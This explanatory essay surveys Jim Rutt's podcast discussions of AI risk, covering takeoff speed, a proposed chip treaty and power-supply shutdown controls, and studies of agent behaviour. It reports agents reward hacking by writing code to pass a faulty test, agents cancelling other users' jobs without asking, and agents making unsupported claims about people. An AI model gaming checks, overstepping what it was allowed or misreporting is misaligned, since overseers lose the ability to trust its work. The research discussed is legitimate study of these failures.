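The largest uncertainty is how long it would take to get from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that outperforms humans at any cognitive task. In March 2024, Rutt described the usual story, in which a machine 1.1 times as smart as a person designs a successor 1.3 times as smart, which designs one twice as smart, and so on up to a thousand times as smart. This takes from hours to a month or two in a fast takeoff, often called "foom", and years or perhaps centuries in a slow one. Rutt had never heard a convincing plan for preserving humanity in the fast case.

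He does not commit to either speed. At a 2009 meeting with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote a book on AI risk with Soares, Rutt argued for the fast version by pointing out how weak human minds are. People hold only four to seven items in working memory, often misremember, and struggle to add three-digit numbers. These limits are a good reason to think machines could go far beyond us, but they are little evidence of how fast that would happen. The speed depends on whether each generation of machines takes less time to build than the one before. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, the whole series is over within two years. If each takes 50% longer than the last, the tenth alone takes about 38 years.

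Soares and Yudkowsky's book includes a scenario in which an AI takes over the world in two years. Soares called that slow, while Rutt called it "pretty damn fast". Soares added that the danger doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, since an AI that never redesigned itself might still become capable enough to take control. Rutt had said something similar in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, recorded at the end of March 2023. He said it hardly matters on galactic time scales whether takeoff lasts 20 minutes or 10,000 years, though it matters a great deal for tactics.

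### Landry and the limits of proof

The guest on that episode, the philosopher Forrest Landry, argued that nobody can make advanced AI safe. He relied on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. It implies that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Landry listed five things a safety guarantee would require: knowing the inputs, modelling the system, predicting its outputs, judging whether they are safe, and blocking them if they are not. He said nobody can do any of them well enough.

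Rutt replied that no one can guarantee a bridge against a 500-mile-an-hour wind, but builders can reduce the risk until the bridge is safe enough to use. Landry answered that engineers have equations that predict how a bridge will behave, while for AI "we have no certainty at all". Rutt then proposed sending a million test questions to a model and studying the statistics of its answers.

Landry's use of the theorem goes too far. The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but programmers have proved important properties of particular ones. A language model with limits on the length of its input and output has a finite number of possible inputs. Checking them all would take far too long, but that is a practical obstacle of the kind Rutt had in mind.

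His reply to the million tests was much better. A model's answers end up on the web, where they become training data for the next model, and people change their behaviour in response to both. Next year's important questions may therefore be unlike any in the test. Even without such changes, a million random trials with no failures would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. At a billion uses a day, that still allows 3,000 failures daily.

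Landry's longer-term fear was that technology would reproduce itself for its own sake, first displacing people from work and then, over centuries, making the planet unfit for life. Chip factories need temperatures that would kill any cell, and computers run best in cold, dry, sterile places. Rutt was unconvinced, and pointed out that farming has done far more damage to nature than computing and that all the world's chip factories would probably fit within 100 square miles. Landry also said that if energy use kept growing as it had for a thousand years, waste heat would make the Earth's surface hotter than the Sun's in under 400 years. That would take growth of more than 5% a year, far above the average of the past thousand years. Rutt answered with the economist Herb Stein's remark that things that can't go on forever will stop.

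Landry had persuaded Rutt that an arms race between companies or armies using modest AI could produce a superintelligence that nobody had planned. Rutt also accepted Landry's hope that people might learn to make wiser choices together, but he did not expect it to happen by 2027 or 2028. He compared humanity to 12-year-olds who have found their grandfather's machine gun in the attic. He had just signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He did not expect a pause, and mainly wanted open-source developers to have time to catch up.

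### Soares and the treaty

Soares bases his case on how AI systems are made. People write and understand the training program, but it adjusts trillions of numbers, and nobody can read the result. When a model threatens a reporter, engineers have no faulty line of code to fix. Rutt thought Soares was overstating this, because researchers had begun to find meaningful features inside the networks. Soares replied that the models were growing faster than anyone's understanding of them. Rutt invited him to define a "Soares threshold", the level of understanding at which he would worry less. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sided with Soares on this point. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) wrote that something "fiendishly complex" was happening inside AI systems, which people could neither fully explain nor predict.

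Soares argued that training can't reliably give an AI the goals its makers want. Evolution "trained" humans to pass on their genes, but they ended up with a taste for rich food, which served that end until people invented foods like Oreos. Similarly, an AI might behave well in training because of tastes that would lead it to behave differently once it has more power. By "wanting" he means only steadily pursuing a result, as a chess computer "wants" to keep its queen. He thought 2025 models did little of this because they could do a 30-minute task but not a 30-hour one. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so by his reasoning there is now more to worry about.

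Rutt questioned whether a model's inner wants matter if people write its goals into the orchestration software, where anyone can read them. Soares thought this would work only while the models were weak, and Rutt partly agreed. Rutt also asked whether an AI well short of superintelligence could work out how to make its successors safe. After all, AlphaFold had solved protein folding, which sceptics had once picked as a problem that even a superintelligence couldn't solve. Soares replied that researchers can check a predicted protein against a real one, but have no correct answers to check a safety plan against. He added that an AI clever enough to solve the safety problem might notice that its own preferences differ from ours, which Rutt called "a very large jump".

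Their sharpest disagreement was about what to do. Soares wants a treaty that would have an international body monitor specialized AI chips and prevent larger training runs. The monitoring might cover any place with more than eight top-end chips. The treaty would also restrict research into smarter-than-human AI. Rutt tentatively called this a mistake. He thinks AI developers are caught in two linked multipolar traps, in which competition pushes every party into a risky action that none of them wants. Companies are racing for money and states for power, so he thinks the treaty would probably fail, after drawing attention away from nearer dangers such as the misuse of weaker AI.

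His alternative is a "priesthood of the power supply", whose members would supervise every facility able to generate a megawatt or more, and the power going into any centre with more than eight of the same chips. If they believed something dangerous was happening, they could first cut the connections into data centres and then, if necessary, shut down every power supply in the region or even the world. Rutt admitted that this would be almost as hard to agree on as a treaty. It also has a flaw he should have noticed, since he and Goertzel estimate that a mainly symbolic AGI might need less than a megawatt. A small private generator could power such a machine without the supervisors knowing. Soares wants to restrict research partly to stop anyone from discovering how to build such a machine.

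### Governing without a forecast

Some complexity researchers have tried to design rules that don't depend on good predictions. In *Lessons from Complex Systems Science for AI Governance* (2025), Noam Kolt, Michal Shur-Ofry and Reuven Cohen drew on public health and climate policy, where governments also have to act under deep uncertainty. They proposed early intervention that can be scaled up, institutions that can adapt, and risk thresholds that trigger a response in time.

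The case for acting early is that faults can spread exponentially among AI agents. If the number affected doubles every day, one bad agent becomes about a thousand after ten days and a million after 20. Adaptive institutions matter because any fixed rule goes out of date. A limit of eight chips, for example, restricts less once someone can do the same work with four. Thresholds let regulators agree in advance on what evidence will make them act, so they don't have to start that argument in an emergency. Rutt's power priests would benefit from a threshold, because in his version they act whenever they "believe" that someone is doing something dangerous.

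Landry's objection about testing applies to thresholds too, because regulators can only set them for quantities they already know to measure. That is a reason to keep revising the list of quantities, and to watch for harms in use as well as in the laboratory. Doing this would take a regulator that understands the technology and can change its rules quickly, and Rutt doesn't believe any present government could provide one.

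## What does he fear when AI enters markets, media and government?

In March 2024 fellow podcaster Vance Crowe guest-hosted The Jim Rutt Show and questioned Rutt about the AI risks he had been collecting. Rutt counted nine, though they overlap. Superintelligent machines could enslave or exterminate humanity. People could use existing AI for surveillance, scams, propaganda and weapons. Competition could force everyone to move too fast. Workers could lose their jobs while inequality grows, and people could lose the skills they hand over to machines. Cheaply produced content could swamp the internet, society could lose its ability to tell what is true, and governments could fail to keep up. Finally, he thinks the social order was already heading for collapse, and AI could speed that up.

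Only the danger from superintelligence requires a machine smarter than people. Most of the others come from people, companies and states reacting to one another.

### Races that nobody wants to run

Rutt's example of a multipolar trap in business is commercial art. Illustrators had to choose between leaving the trade, keeping only the richest customers, and adopting image generators such as Midjourney, because those who didn't use the generators would lose work to those who did.

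In an invented example of the trap, two illustrators each sell 100 pictures a year at $500, so each earns $50,000. One adopts an image generator, cuts her price to $300 and wins 180 of the 200 orders. She now earns $54,000 and her rival $10,000. The rival then adopts it too, they split the orders again, and each earns $30,000. Each illustrator earns more by adopting the tool, whatever the other does, yet both end up earning $20,000 a year less than before. This is a real trap for the artists, but for everyone else it is ordinary price competition, and customers get the same 200 pictures for $40,000 less.

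The race between the United States and China is more dangerous, because an accident could harm everyone. Rutt saw some truth in the usual argument that China won't slow down if America does, and that America is doomed if China reaches superintelligence first. But winning the race helps only if the winner can control what it has built, which Rutt doubts in a fast takeoff. If both governments expected to lose control, each would prefer to stop provided the other did, and their main problem would be verifying that the other had stopped. Whether the race continues therefore depends partly on what leaders believe about the danger. This supports Soares's case for a treaty, which Rutt expected to fail because of the race.

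### Joe Edelman's way out

In October 2025, Rutt discussed a more hopeful approach with Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, which studies how to align AI, markets and democracies with what people value. Edelman argued in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325* that markets and elections record only which of a few options people pick, not why they pick it. He wants "thick models of value", which describe what a person pays attention to when making a choice that seems right to them. For example, an AI agent renting out a holiday home would ask the owner which past guests she had been glad to have and why, then look for the same qualities in new guests.

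Rutt tested the idea on breakfast cereal. Companies first sold it as a health food, but in the 1960s one found that children would pester their mothers for sugary cereal, and the others followed. Edelman said the companies had misread their customers, since the market recorded the purchase but not the later regret about cavities. Rutt replied that a chief executive lasts about three and a half years and needs only two good quarters to cash in his stock options. Edelman proposed replacing the consumer and stock markets with something that understands what buyers and shareholders care about.

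Rutt also made a smaller, more practical proposal, in which a broker would bundle 10,000 people who use Claude to learn, and pay Anthropic more if they learned and less if they didn't. Rutt liked that the results would pay off in dollars. The arrangement would also change what the seller earns, which a better description of the buyers wouldn't do by itself. But someone would have to measure the learning, and a company paid according to a score can profit by raising it without teaching anyone anything.

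Rutt's main objection was that the agents would lie. An agent for ten fraternity boys would tell the landlord's agent whatever got them the house, and could create fake websites to support its story. He had seen people exploiting online services by 1982. Edelman agreed that such a system needs reputations and ways of vouching for people, but said many others were working on those. Dividing the research this way is reasonable, but the scheme isn't safe to launch until that work is finished.

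### What AI agents do in company

Two 2026 studies give some idea of how agents behave in groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could report the fault, or submit correct code and fail. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the design of each in advance.

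Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did when they could see that the automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat. An AI reviewer helped less than one would hope. It rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. One likely reason is that agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three more rounds, cheating reached 30% where the honest agents stayed silent but stayed at 12% where they posted warnings.

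These results support Rutt's view that the behaviour of a group can differ greatly from that of its members. They also show that behaviour depends heavily on the model and the task. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, no agents cheated.

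Edelman's landlords and renters would each have their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared that arrangement with a single coordinator that served everyone. The researchers wrote 77 scenarios in which several users had to share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging software changes, and ran them on up to five models.

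The teams usually did worse than the coordinator. With the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as only a side dish. The agent completing the order had almost always been sent the request, but had it in view only about half to two-thirds of the time.

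Little of this resembles a multipolar trap, since an agent gains nothing by sitting idle or missing a message. But some of the behavior is close to what Rutt fears, as GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, and Claude agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the group orders and bookings. However, Claude Opus 5, one of the tested models, judged which claims were unsupported, and the study doesn't show that the agents meant to deceive.

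Several failures had simple fixes. Teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when a lead agent was told to rank jobs by value. In the clinic, better instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for its coordinator. But each fix suited one setting, and on the open internet nobody can appoint a lead agent or give everyone the same instructions.

### The flood of sludge

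Rutt's fears for the media start with the falling cost of writing. A language model can write a recipe page that never quite gets to the recipe for almost no money, and a few advertisements pay for it. Rutt calls such bad-faith content the flood of sludge, and expects people to spread conspiracy theories the same way. Developers then collect the pages as training data for new models, which write more pages. He leaves open what this would do to the next generation of models.

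The best-known experiments on the question are from 2024. In *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model on the output of an earlier one and repeated this over several generations. The models lost rare material first and eventually produced nonsense. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, compares what happens when each generation's output replaces the old data and when it is added to the old data. In their simplest mathematical case, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after 100 generations it is 100 times as large as after one. When the output is added instead, the error follows the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, so it never exceeds about 1.64 times its size after one generation.

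Developers can keep their older text, so models are unlikely to collapse into nonsense. Models have also improved greatly since Rutt raised the problem. But neither experiment covered pages written to mislead. A model could stay fluent and still learn a falsehood that thousands of such pages repeat.

Rutt's proposed defence is a personal AI agent that reads everything before its owner does, removes the sludge and lets through some surprises. He has told young entrepreneurs that there is a trillion dollars to be made from it. He cites email as a precedent. In the mid-1990s, it seemed to him that spam had almost made email unusable, until filters began to identify spam from the statistics of its wording. Such filters became common only in the early 2000s, so the solution took longer than he remembers. He argued that if a filter lets through one page in a hundred, the sludge has to be a hundred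 times as effective to be profitable.

That is correct if costs stay the same, but AI is lowering them. Suppose a page costs $10 to write and earns one cent per reader. It needs 1,000 readers to break even, or 100,000 potential readers if a filter hides it from 99% of them. If AI cuts the cost to ten cents, the page needs only ten readers, or 1,000 potential readers with the filter, the same number it needed before either AI or the filter.

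Sludge is also harder to define than spam. Hardly anyone wants scam emails, but many people enjoy conspiracy theories, and an agent that learns its owner's tastes may deliver more of them. By October 2025 Rutt was worried about the agents themselves. He told Edelman that he loves AI assistants and uses them all the time, but that they could become massive channels for manipulation. Edelman wants assistants that help people think through their values without planting new ones. Rutt asked how to separate that from correcting false beliefs, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. Edelman said his work mostly didn't address facts, although he too feared that AI could lead people further from the truth than social media had.

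### Sixty years or thirty?

Rutt calls the present social, political and economic order "Game A". He believes it will destroy itself, perhaps through climate change, an engineered virus or AI. In 2024 he guessed that this might take as long as 60 years, or only 30 if AI speeds everything up.

His example was Nvidia's Blackwell system, which the chip company had announced that week. The new chips would make AI cheaper. Nvidia was also offering tools to help its suppliers design components and its customers design data centres, so that customers would buy more chips. Rutt called this a triple speed-up. He also said ChatGPT had made him at least three times as fast at writing software.

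Neither the 60-year nor the 30-year figure comes from a model. To halve the total time by tripling the speed of some of the work, AI would have to speed up work that takes three-quarters of that time. Faster programming doesn't speed up global warming by nearly as much. Some of the work that AI speeds up, such as developing vaccines, would also give Game A more time.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a broader reason for doubt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the later stages, which move at human speed as companies build products, people try them, and organisations change how they work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which leaves many chances to intervene even if AI learns to improve itself.

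The evidence on adoption partly supports them. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses US Census Bureau survey data, 18% of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and more than half of those used it in three or fewer parts of the business. Individuals have adopted AI faster. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* found that 62% of individuals used generative AI in May 2026, though only a quarter of users used it daily. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concluded that people were adopting AI faster than most technologies in history.

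These limits protect society from some of Rutt's risks more than others. A hospital needs new procedures, training and legal advice before it can hand decisions to AI, but someone producing sludge needs only an account and a website. Slow adoption by firms is therefore a good argument against his 30-year timeline, but not against his fears for the media.

### Who loses work

In 2024, Rutt doubted that AI would reduce the total number of jobs. He pointed out that American unemployment had been below 4% for more than two years, and that John Maynard Keynes had wrongly predicted in 1930 that within 100 years most people would work no more than 15 hours a week. But Rutt thought AI would probably increase inequality. He expected it to favour educated people who work with words over those who work with their hands, as he thinks the economy has done since about 1975.

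The bet on words has gone badly so far. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the missing workers had never been hired. The researchers also cited higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, so AI may explain only part of the gap.

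New graduates show the same pattern. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13% among graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI. Meanwhile, a *Wall Street Journal* headline from September 2026, listed on the Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* page, described one of the best job markets in years for Americans without college degrees.

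Rutt's caution about the total number of jobs has held up better, since the rest of the economy gained far more jobs than offices lost. His view of inequality also has some support. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations and found that real wage growth slowed where people used AI heavily. The effect was largest for the lowest-paid workers and not significant for the highest-paid. Edlich and Slok work for the investment firm Apollo, and their data end in 2025. If they are right, senior lawyers may still earn the premium that Rutt predicted, while graduates who would have worked under them can't find jobs.

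### Bad information and a government from 1787

Rutt told Crowe that people were already misusing existing AI, but that he expected the most serious harm from epistemic decay combined with weak government. He was still writing about epistemic decay in October 2025, when he published an essay with "Our Collapsing Epistemic Commons" in its title.

He reasons that this combination blocks the solutions to all the other problems. Voters who can't tell what is true choose poor leaders and can't judge their policies. The leaders then fail to regulate AI, which goes on producing bad information. Lost skills make the problem worse: Rutt has noticed that people who never learned to multiply in their heads struggle to agree on the rough size of a number, and they may not notice when a politician's figure is wrong by a factor of a hundred. The American constitution, meanwhile, dates from 1787, when the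 country had about three million people and a letter to London took five or six weeks. Rutt put a present-day senator's chance of making intelligent decisions about his list at close to zero.

This is a good argument for putting government near the top of the list, because a competent government could reduce several risks at once. It is weaker as a forecast, because Rutt's evidence for the decay doesn't show how much AI adds to it. That evidence was mainly the change in attitudes to vaccines during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, and his feeling that society was getting worse at doing things.

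Some of his remedies are personal. He stays off social media for about six months every year, advises people to turn off notifications, and thinks giving TikTok to a 12-year-old may be worse than giving them cigarettes. He suggests that families agree on a code word, so that a scammer using a cloned voice can't trick them into sending $5,000 for bail. He also mentioned with interest the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal to make passing off an AI as a human a serious crime. He wants a new political system that attracts better people to government. He hopes nobody will have to let AI write the laws, but admits it might become necessary.

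A new political system needs the public judgment that Rutt thinks people are losing, but Game B, his alternative order, could start without persuading a whole country. He told Edelman that nobody could get there in one leap, and suggested starting with "membranes", small communities that live inside the present system but govern themselves differently. His model is the Mennonites, who have their own ways of making decisions and lending money, and whose communities have made different choices about using milking machines. If such groups did visibly better than their neighbours, others might copy them until the whole society tipped into Game B.

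That could work for problems a community can keep out, such as addictive apps or sludge. It would help much less with a race between the United States and China, because a community that refuses to build dangerous AI is still exposed to what everyone else builds. When Rutt asked what might go wrong with Edelman's institutions, Edelman said they could become powerful enough that someone could take them over and misuse them. Rutt agreed, and compared it to what the music business did to rock and roll.
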